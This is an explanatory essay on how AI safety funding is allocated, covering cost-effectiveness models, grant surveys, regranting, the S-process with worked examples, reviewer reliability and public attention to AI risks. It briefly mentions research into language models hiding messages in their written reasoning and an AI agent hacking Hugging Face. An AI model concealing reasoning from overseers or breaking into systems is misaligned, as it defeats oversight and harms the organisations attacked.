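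In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is lowered to 0.1 percent or if spending is made a fifth as effective. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input. Its range in the simulations is a guess, since no country has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right amount. His model gives good reason to think that society spends too little if the risk is near 1 percent and money helps at all, but a grantmaker can't use it to choose between funding interpretability and AI control.

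The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that compare individual programmes by counting the research they produce, leaving out the risk of catastrophe. The unit is a "quality-adjusted research year", one year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the subject more relevant. A professor's year counts as ten scientist years, and a doctoral student's or an engineer's as a tenth of one. The benefit of a programme is the number of these years with the programme minus the number without it.

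*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with an imaginary programme that supports ten undergraduates for $200,000. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so the programme produces 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The model then adjusts for the participants' career prospects and ability, the relevance of their work, their productivity at different ages, and the chance that they leave AI. It also values research done a year from now at 20 percent less than research done today, because early work can shape a young field.

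The results below include the Center's estimates for three conference events, which it modelled in the same way.

| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
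| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

One scientist can produce 84 adjusted years in a single year because the model assumes someone ten times as able as average, working on a subject ten times as relevant as the standard one. The social event ranks first because it cost about $15 per guest, many of the guests were professors, and the model assumes that attending shifted their research very slightly towards safety for many years, though nobody measured that shift. The Center also expects social events to scale badly, so a donor with $1 million could not buy 29,000 research years by funding nearly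 200 of them.

Each adjustment can greatly change a result. The estimate for undergraduate stipends goes from 560 years per $1 million to 2,600, then 18,000, then 340. Reasonable disagreement about which research is relevant could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of 1,000. Most inputs are first guesses that the modellers collected from people in the field and then adjusted. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check the figures for their own programme. The Center's summer course did badly, but the Center had already discontinued it, so the result was easy to publish.

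The rankings within a group are less sensitive to assumptions than the totals. Changing the 20 percent discount has a large effect on how much good every student programme appears to do, but usually little effect on their order. The exception is the student group, which includes doctoral students who will produce research soon. It ranks first if early research is much more valuable, and ties for last if later research is much more valuable.

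The value of a journalist, a law or a think tank can't be measured in research years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, therefore asked people with experience of AI alignment how many different achievements compared with one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that 61 people replied and that Alexander discarded 11 of them, mostly for failing a question that tested whether they had understood the task. Among the remaining 50, the median value of an extra researcher was $125,000, so $1 million given to a good grantmaker was worth eight researchers.

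The survey's values for policy drew the strongest objections. Respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy, meaning a shift in the expected outcome from the middle of the range of possible policies to the 55th percentile. Based on their median answers, this was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a grantmaker, 13 technical academics or 32.5 people making good explanatory videos. One reader, who admitted to a bias towards policy work, thought this was far too low because the government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. A third thought the five-point improvement was too vague to value.

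The estimates also imply, just as oddly, that the five-point improvement would take 93 typical policy staff but only four or five extraordinary ones, and that one extraordinary technical researcher is worth more than a new organisation. Some of this probably comes from combining medians, since the person with the middle answer on one question may have an extreme answer on the next. Alexander warned that the estimates varied widely and were only a very rough starting point. Giving more weight to the respondents he trusted most made little difference, which suggests that a few careless answers aren't the only problem.

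The $125,000 is also easy to misuse. Alexander rounded the median to $100,000, and a commenter pointed out that adding one person to a MATS group costs only a fourth or fifth of that, which makes MATS look like a bargain. But respondents were valuing a typical graduate, and the last person admitted may be weaker. Many participants have also spent hundreds of hours learning the subject before they arrive, often with help from other donor-funded organisations.

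### Objections to the estimates

Insurers can price house fires from past records, but there are no AI catastrophes to count, so any figure for how much a project lowers the risk is somebody's opinion. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt argued that people make a hidden judgement about the odds whenever they choose between projects. Writing the judgement down lets other people find mistakes in it. Cotton-Barratt also built simple models for estimating the chance of success when almost nothing is known about how hard a problem is.

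This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a funder can avoid guessing, but it doesn't make the guesses accurate. A donor can think that AI control deserves more money than agent foundations without believing any particular number, and a made-up number tends to look like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet. It helps to use ranges and to check whether a different guess would change the decision.

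Other critics object to multiplying tiny chances by vast stakes. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, each extra $1 million for the illustrative field with $1.5 billion a year saves about 77,000 lives on average, or one life for $13. If trillions of future people count too, a project with one chance in a billion of saving them is worth thousands of lives. A donor who accepts this reasoning without limits could end up funding whoever describes the largest disaster, however small the chance of preventing it.

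Jones's paper partly answers this objection. He counted only people alive today and used a risk of 1 percent, which most people wouldn't call tiny if it were the risk of a flight crashing. In his model, the best amount to spend also drops to zero when the risk is small enough. But a single grant still has only a minute effect on the risk to the world. For most safety research that seems acceptable, since each grant pays for a small part of a joint effort that could plausibly succeed. The objection is much stronger against a project whose only attraction is an enormous payoff at odds nobody can check.

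Safety work can also do harm, which makes the formula's numerator negative. Training from human feedback was once a safety proposal, but by helping to make language models popular, it may have sped up the race that many safety donors fear. Open Philanthropy gave a grant to OpenAI, and a commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) wrote that the grant looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed without the grant, so its value remains uncertain even in hindsight.

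A careful estimate can include bad outcomes. A 10 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points gives an expected reduction of 0.01 points, and an equal chance of raising the risk by the same amount cancels that benefit. But the harm often comes through a chain of events that no one thought of when making the grant, so it makes sense to study the worst plausible result separately and to look harder at projects where that result is very bad, even if the average looks fine.

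The last objection is that safety funders have trouble learning whether their grants worked. A health charity can find out whether fewer children die, but if no AI catastrophe happens, a safety funder won't know whether its grants prevented one or whether none was going to happen. Funders can track intermediate results, such as whether a company adopts a new test or whether a trainee gets a research job. The Center's research years are one such measure, but they measure effort rather than safety.

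Coefficient Giving accepts much of this uncertainty by practicing hits-based giving, in which a funder expects many grants to fail and relies on a few large successes. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* treats a 10 percent chance of a return of 30,000 times the cost as equal to a near-certain return of 3,000 times. The best-known hit is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crop yields, which led to the Green Revolution and, by some accounts, saved more than a billion people from starvation. Another is the contraceptive pill, whose crucial early research was funded by a single donor, Katharine McCormick. A funder who demanded strong evidence first would probably have rejected both. Early evidence is also expensive to produce, so funders who demand it favor ideas that others have already funded.

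Hits-based giving is a sensible reply to the complaint that most projects will fail, but it makes the feedback problem worse. A funder who makes 20 grants, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 12 percent chance of no successes, so a long run of failures is weak evidence about the funder's judgement. In AI safety, the funder may not be able to tell even when a grant has succeeded. The famous examples are also a biased sample, because few people write histories of bold grants that failed.

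### Whether the estimates change grants

In global health, numerical estimates affect where money goes. Coefficient Giving converts every benefit into a common unit, the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 of these units. It uses a minimum return, which it calls its "bar", to decide what is worth funding. With a bar of 2,000, each dollar has to produce at least 2,000 units, so Coefficient would normally pay at most $50 for a year of healthy life.

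One of its examples is a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that the scanner would be accurate, that national regulators would use it, and that they would then get lead out of the paint market. Multiplying these estimates gave an expected fall of 0.16 percent in the world's burden of lead poisoning, or about 23,000 years of healthy life. The expected return was about 6,500 units per dollar, well above the bar, and Coefficient made the grant. This estimate was uncertain too, but much of it was based on data about how many people are harmed by lead.

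Coefficient also uses the bar to compare whole programmes. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the aim as funding each area until another dollar would do about the same amount of good in each. If one area runs short of good proposals, Coefficient moves money to the others.

The bar changes with the supply of money. It was about 2,100 after Coefficient Giving lost assets and found better opportunities in 2023, and later fell to about 2,000 as the assets recovered. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to about 1,000, which allows grants to cost up to $100 per year of healthy life. Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 commitment to projects recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects donors to have much more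 money in future. It chose to give so much of the extra money to GiveWell's recommendations partly on the basis of the estimates.

Coefficient publishes no such figure for AI safety. Muehlhauser mentions "our ROI bar" (a minimum return on investment) when explaining why some groups that could use more money don't get it, but he gives no number. Coefficient says that similar principles guide all its work and that its methods are most developed in global health. A numerical bar would be less useful in AI safety than in global health. At $100 for a year of healthy life, saving someone with 40 healthy years ahead is worth up to $4,000. In the illustrative example, the AI safety field saved a life for $13, so a grant would still meet the bar if the assumed effect were 300 times too large. Someone who thinks the assumed effect is 3,000 times too large would reject the same grant, and no data could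 show whether that person is right.

In practice, Coefficient's AI team looks for gaps in the field and tries to fill them. Muehlhauser says staff choose a missing project, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, then find a founder and help start the new organisation. The team has shifted towards this work as it has come to expect advanced AI sooner, and closed a call for proposals to make time. Staff estimate value largely by judgement, drawing on hundreds of earlier grants and private information about grantees' performance.

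The shortage of grantmakers also complicates the formula. A grantmaker who allocates $30 million a year in about 2,000 working hours allocates $15,000 an hour, so the team should consider the good it does per hour of its own time as well as per dollar. A large grant to a familiar organisation can be better than several small grants that do more good per dollar, because the small ones take longer to investigate. Alexander, commenting on Muehlhauser's article, said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million and wondered why they still had room for more funding. Muehlhauser replied that some might not meet the standard for funding, while others were waiting for someone to investigate them.

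There is less evidence that the published AI safety models have changed any grants. The Center for AI Safety said it had used its models to help evaluate its own programmes. A reader asked whether the results had changed those programmes, but the discussion ended without an answer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does use estimates of marginal value directly to set its grants, but these are its evaluators' own judgements. In October 2026 Alexander began a new survey that asks people to value about 80 achievements in AI safety. In a second version, they predict his answers, so that he can separate real disagreements from random noise. He hopes to model parts of AI grantmaking and perhaps one day automate them.

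## How do grantmakers choose among proposals?

No formula can yet rank AI safety proposals, so most grants depend on somebody's judgement. Suppose three researchers want $300,000 to study whether language models can hide messages in the reasoning they write out before answering. A programme officer at a foundation might find the researchers, or the researchers might answer a published call for proposals, approach someone who has a budget to give away, or enter a round in which a dozen people evaluate the same applications. These routes differ in who sets the topics, who can apply and who decides.

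### Programme officers and published calls

A programme officer is an employee who makes a foundation's grants in one subject. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, according to Manifund, so the three researchers might hear from an officer before they had asked anyone for money. The officer would then investigate them and write up the case for a grant. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises junior posts on Coefficient's technical safety team, says the job also includes interviewing outside experts and pitching neglected projects to people who could take them on. The officer chooses whom to talk to within the foundation's chosen subject, and someone the officer doesn't know may never find out about those conversations, even if they have a better idea.

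A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delays, which helps explain how it could approve Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute in 12 days. Researchers wait less and each officer handles more grants, but fewer colleagues have a chance to spot a mistake. Mistakes are also getting more expensive, since most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

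A call for proposals lets researchers apply even if the grantmaker doesn't know them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, which staff had chosen with technical advisers, and invited applications from experts and from people who had barely thought about those areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Staff asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. A small grant might then need only a short video call, while a larger one needed longer discussions. Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million.

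The three researchers would have done well here, because hidden messages in a model's reasoning was one of eight areas the staff marked as favourites. The staff set a high bar for three other areas and advised applicants to avoid them. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. It discouraged entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although in the same document it took seriously the possibility that no current approach would be enough. Staff may have expected such proposals to be weak or hard to judge. Even a call open to everyone can determine much about the research before anyone applies.

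Other funders write narrower calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Applicants should need less than an hour to complete the form and should get a final decision within eight weeks. Academic funders can be much slower. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May 2026 and planned to decide over the summer, but it had not announced any recipients by 1 November.

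### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen person, who makes grants without asking a committee. On Manifund's platform, anyone can post a public proposal, and a regrantor can fund it within days. Nobody has to list eligible topics first, and regrantors have funded research as well as a musical about AI safety, part of a feature film, a TikTok channel and many students' trips to conferences.

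Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each on average. With grants that small, the three researchers would probably have to convince several regrantors, or use a first grant to get started while they looked for the rest of the money.

Regrantors often rely on personal knowledge. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors brought the total to $365,000. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the team. Someone who has worked with an applicant can know things that an application wouldn't show, such as whether the applicant finishes projects. An equally good applicant who knows none of the 22 regrantors has to persuade one of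 them through a web page.

Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons alongside the grant amounts, so outsiders can at least see when a regrantor funded someone because they knew them. One regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue, disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a version of regranting for urgent requests. About 40 people, whom it calls speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Their approval also guarantees an applicant a place in the fund's main round, so they help decide who is considered for larger sums.

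### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which combines many people's judgements without requiring them to agree. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each evaluator, called a recommender, specifies a curve showing how much good the next dollar to an applicant would do and how that value falls as the applicant gets more. The funder specifies similar curves for the value of giving each recommender more money to direct. Software uses both sets of curves to calculate grants. Recommenders can revise their curves as they discuss the applications, and the funder makes the final adjustments.

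An example shows how this handles disagreement. Funders A and B have $2 million each and give $1 million per turn. They score the first and second million to three projects as follows, with the averages added:

| Project | A: first, second | B: first, second | Average: first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 7 | 4, 2 | 7, 4.5 |
| Y | 8, 3 | 7, 5 | 7.5, 4 |
| Z | 1, 0 | 9, 1 | 5, 0.5 |

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the process as participants taking turns, each giving to the remaining option they score highest. For example, A goes first and gives $1 million to X, which A scores at 10. B gives $1 million to Z, which B scores at 9. A then gives $1 million to Y, because A scores Y's first million at 8 and X's second at 7. B's best remaining option is Y's second million, which B scores at 5. X and Z each receive $1 million, and Y receives $2 million.

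If the funders instead pool their $4 million and spend it in order of average score, the first million goes to Y (7.5), the second to X (7), the third to Z (5) and the fourth to X again (4.5). X gets $2 million, and Y and Z get $1 million each.

The two methods differ only on the last million. Averaging gives it to X, because A's score of 7 outweighs B's preference for Y. Compared with the other method, this raises the value of the outcome from 22 to 26 by A's scores but lowers it from 25 to 22 by B's. Half the money is B's, so B has a reason to leave the pool.

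Averaging also treats a 7 from A as equal to a 7 from B. If B exaggerated and scored Y's second million at 7, the average for that million would rise to 5 and Y would get the money. When the funders take turns, B could double every score without changing the result, because only the order of B's preferences matters.

Taking turns has weaknesses too. If B went first, X would get $2 million after all. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a rule that avoids this by splitting the cost of shared choices in proportion to the funders' budgets. Both funders want to fund Y's first million, so each pays half. A spends its remaining $1.5 million on X, while B gives $1 million to Z and $500,000 more to Y. X and Y end up with $1.5 million each, whoever goes first.

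A funder can still gain by hiding an interest. If A pretended not to care about Y and spent everything on X, B would pay for Y's first million alone, and A would get a better result by its own scores. Mowshowitz accepts that participants can game the process but says they can't do it without being obvious. The risk of being noticed works as a deterrent as long as the group is small enough for people to know each other.

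The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses averaging. It adds an artificial recommender to the software, with curves that are the mean of everyone's. In 2025 this "Synthetic Mean Recommender" supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, but none of the $1.6 million for MIRI. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from recommenders in one of the fund's three tracks, and the pattern was similar for PIBBSS, which supports researchers from other sciences. Under pure averaging, organisations like MIRI and PIBBSS could lose funding to ones that most recommenders moderately like.

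Once the curves exist, the fund can also rerun the calculation with more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) did this with an extra $5 million to suggest grants that other donors could make.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The fund's 2026 main round had two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn publishes his priorities, and *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) summarises them for applicants. The priorities include limits on AI, such as liability laws and off switches, and attempts to make advanced AI go well, such as safety controls built into chips. The recommenders have a lot of freedom in applying these priorities, and Tallinn's past grants include advocacy for the legal rights of rivers.

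The round's 115 recommended grants total $63.13 million, more than twice the high end of its estimate. The table shows the total for each track in millions of dollars.

| Source of the recommendation | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
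| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 3.58 | none | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

The Freedom Track's $31.22 million in 2026 is the amount its recommenders directed, not the amount given to projects about freedom. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that each special track has separate recommenders who focus on its values, but they can consider any eligible application. In 2025, the fund also sorted its grants by what the applicants had asked for. Freedom Track recommenders accounted for $13.99 million that year, while applications aimed only at freedom got $1.11 million and those aimed at both freedom and fairness got $10.71 million. In 2026, three of the twelve human recommenders directed about half of the round because the funders chose to give those three recommenders' curves so much weight.

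The size of the round was less surprising. The fund has regularly spent more than it forecast, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In the first half of 2023, for example, it estimated $10 million and spent $21 million. Cautious estimates keep the funders from promising too much, but an organisation might skip a long application if it thinks only $2 million to $4 million is available for its subject.

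The round also had problems unrelated to the formula. In September 2026 Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the fund's rounds, wrote that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company had also declined to handle some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. It said it didn't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame public discussion of AI.

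Part of the confusion concerned a panel of nine outside organisations that the company asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. In its early messages, the company wrongly said the panel could approve or veto them. Even without a veto, the arrangement is awkward because organisations that compete for the fund's grants were also advising on them. The company named four of the nine, and the fund had recommended money for at least three of those four in 2025.

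A recommendation isn't final either. Three days after publishing the list, the fund withdrew a grant to an individual researcher over public statements it found objectionable. Under the S-process, the three researchers in the example would apply in April, learn the result at the end of September and perhaps wait longer for the money.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, adapts the S-process for any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, bring their own, or pick projects themselves. Individuals, companies and nonprofits can all apply. No donor can block another's grant, and there are no special tracks. The platform also imported live applications from other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing and spending much of its remaining money through the platform's first round.

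Several changes respond to complaints about the older fund. Applicants answer four questions and don't need a speculator's approval. Evaluators don't have to look at every application or attend meetings. For urgent projects, donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the other evaluators agree to fund it in the next round, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget.

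Habryka has a lot of influence over the result. Evaluators need an invitation from him or from a donor. His staff also rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it, and a reader of his announcement asked how much those ratings would affect funding. Evaluators can ignore the ratings, but with hundreds of applications to get through, they will probably start with the highest-rated ones.

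Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3 percent. If evaluators directed all of the $45 million expected in the first round at the full rate, they would earn $900,000 in total, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed by November. The fee rewards evaluators for doing work that donors trust, but it also gives them a reason to recommend whatever donors already like. Habryka expects evaluators who avoid discussion to attract less money.

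### What evaluators can do in the time they have

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Many evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process are researchers or writers with other jobs. The fund asks them for about 30 hours, which would allow nine minutes for each of 200 applications.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of the 2026 recommenders, reports that the organisers asked recommenders to spend an hour looking at the tops of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The recommender doesn't remember reading any application in full and says colleagues often worked from AI summaries. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after an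 objection. Another recommender in the round, who thought they might be the colleague in question, said the curves made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the essay.

The organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide the others among themselves. That would still leave only 36 minutes for each. They also said that applications had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200, and that a shorter form would attract more careless ones. One of the process's harshest critics, who wrote the essay, still guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

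Experience helps only partly. Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times and already knew many of the applicants in 2026, but still felt short of time after working well beyond the 30 hours. He wrote that nobody could keep more than 200 applications in their head and that the process was "clearly breaking down". Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in the two previous rounds he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

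One of his rules was to give low priority to organisations that train new people, because he expected other evaluators to favour them. This is sensible if he is right about the other evaluators, but if several recommenders make the same guess without checking, a good training programme could get no funding.

The open round on grantmaking.ai was limited by money, whereas Coefficient is limited by how many proposals its staff can investigate. The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6 percent. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money. At the round's average of about $30,000 per grant, funding those 58 would have cost less than $1.8 million. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports both limits in a program that covers many subjects besides AI. The program funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ones because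 nobody could study them closely enough.

### Why familiar projects have an advantage

An evaluator with half an hour will look for signs of quality that are quick to check. The most obvious is a track record, which is a reasonable sign because people who have finished good research before are more likely to do it again. Another is a recommendation from a trusted colleague. A known method also helps, because the evaluator can tell what a good result would look like. This favors the study of hidden reasoning over a new mathematical theory of goals, whose value might take an expert weeks to assess.

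Mowshowitz warns donors that the proposals that are easiest to understand probably have funding already, so the easy ones still looking for money may be those that other funders examined and rejected. He advises people to support good work that they know about and that large donors would struggle to assess. This is the best argument for regranting, because regrantors have local knowledge that a distant committee lacks.

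The people with local knowledge mostly know each other. Mowshowitz first served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He later noted in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that most of the money in that round had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. The field has grown since then, and open calls and BlueDot Impact's small grants now reach many newcomers. BlueDot made more than 1,200 grants in its first year of giving at scale, and the form for its smaller grants takes about 15 minutes.

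Some funders also share evaluators and donors. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, were recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both, and Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient. If one of these funders turns the three researchers down, they can apply to another, but they may get the same person's opinion twice. There are therefore fewer independent judgements than funds. Overlap has some benefits, though, since an experienced evaluator can remember that a team missed its last three deadlines.

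### How reliable are the judgements?

Researchers in other fields have tested whether grant reviewers agree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues had 43 scientists review 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for two different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the study shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, but it doesn't test whether they can spot a terrible one.

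Reviewers' scores can still be informative. Li and Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), studied more than 130,000 grants that the same agency had funded. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse received about 15 percent fewer citations, after adjusting for the researchers' previous records. Citations are an imperfect measure of good science and would be a worse measure of safety, but this is evidence against replacing reviewers with a lottery. A lottery among the proposals near the cut-off is easier to defend, because reviewers' rankings are least reliable there.

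Small differences in scores near the cut-off can also affect researchers' funding for years. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), followed Dutch scientists who had applied for an early-career grant. Those just above the cut-off won more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below, although reviewers had given them nearly identical scores. This was partly because the unsuccessful applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards. A track record can therefore partly reflect early luck, and funders who rely on it give a further advantage to applicants who were lucky early on.

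The same thing could easily happen in AI safety. A first grant lets a researcher write the paper and build the contacts that make a second application convincing, and a rejected applicant can take a well-paid job at an AI company instead of reapplying. But the field has many small funders and evaluators who often know the applicants' work well. They might agree more often than medical reviewers do, either because they know more or because they have all heard the same opinions.

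No published study has tested any of this on AI safety grants. Nobody has sent the same proposals to two independent panels and compared the results, or followed the applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Nor has anyone used each of the four methods on similar proposals and checked a few years later which had funded better research.

Some of the records needed to study these choices probably exist. The S-process stores several recommenders' curves for the same applications. Recommenders discuss them before the end, so a fair test of agreement would have to use the first versions. The open round funded 33 projects and left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded. In two years, a researcher could check how many projects in each group had finished their work.

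## Why do some AI risks get public attention and others not?

People hear about some AI risks far more often than others. Most spend a few seconds on a news story about AI, while a grant evaluator may spend half an hour on an application. Sudden harm is probably easier to grasp in a few seconds than gradual harm. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network does its damage in days. People who consult AI about every choice might lose the ability to decide without it, but that would happen over years, with no clear date to report.

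Americans say they worry about both AI hacking and dependence on AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. In that poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Public attention is much less even. Mowshowitz reports that the hacking of Hugging Face led to a lawsuit and came up repeatedly at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. There has been no comparable event involving growing dependence on AI.

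### Ease of recall and dread

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. The shortcut is often sensible because people usually remember common things more easily, but fame and drama also make things memorable.

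Anyone who followed the news in 2026 can recall AI agents hacking a company, but it is much harder to recall somebody losing the ability to make decisions. Films supply examples too. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about an October 2026 poll brought up *Terminator*. His main worry was losing his job, which he pictured as self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. A gradual risk like job loss can be easy to recall if people have an image for it.

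Some experts think the familiar images of AI mislead people about its risks. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which makes it easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. A survey respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when slow harms to society can also accumulate. These are individual opinions, and another respondent thought the biggest mistake was to rule out catastrophe altogether.

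People fear some well-known risks more than others for reasons other than memory. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two factors explained most of the differences. One was dread, which was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly or unfair to those exposed. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more dread people felt, the more they wanted strict regulation. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

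An AI agent loose on the internet would score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dependence on AI is also unfamiliar, because it is new, hard to see and slow, but it inspires little dread. People choose to use chatbots, and everyday uses such as asking where to eat aren't deadly. Slovic's theory is therefore consistent with people intensely fearing some gradual risks, such as radiation, which can take decades to kill.

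Slovic also explained that a small accident can cause great alarm when people take it as a sign of worse to come. That is why the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to costly new rules and strong opposition to nuclear power, even though it killed nobody. The Hugging Face hack also killed nobody, and it mattered mostly for what it suggested about future agents with more skill and access to more important systems.

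### What the press covers, and for how long

During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They compared the answers with the news these voters could see. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported a correlation of 0.97 between how much the media emphasized the main issues and how important voters considered them. The press seemed to influence which issues people thought about, whether or not it changed their opinions.

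A correlation can't show whether news coverage shapes people's priorities or follows them, since editors also choose stories that their readers already care about. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Iyengar and colleagues tested this by altering the evening news that volunteers watched for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weak national defence came to think defence was a more important problem. So the news affects people's priorities, although the near-perfect match in Chapel Hill probably reflects influence in both directions.

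Editors can report a hack on the day a company discloses it and then follow the investigation, the lawsuit and the hearing. For a gradual problem such as dependence on AI, they have to wait for a new study or poll. Data centres also affect electricity bills gradually, but each one is a large building that needs permission from local officials, so the local press has a site to photograph and a vote to cover. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61 percent of registered voters said they disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8 percent said they liked such leaders.

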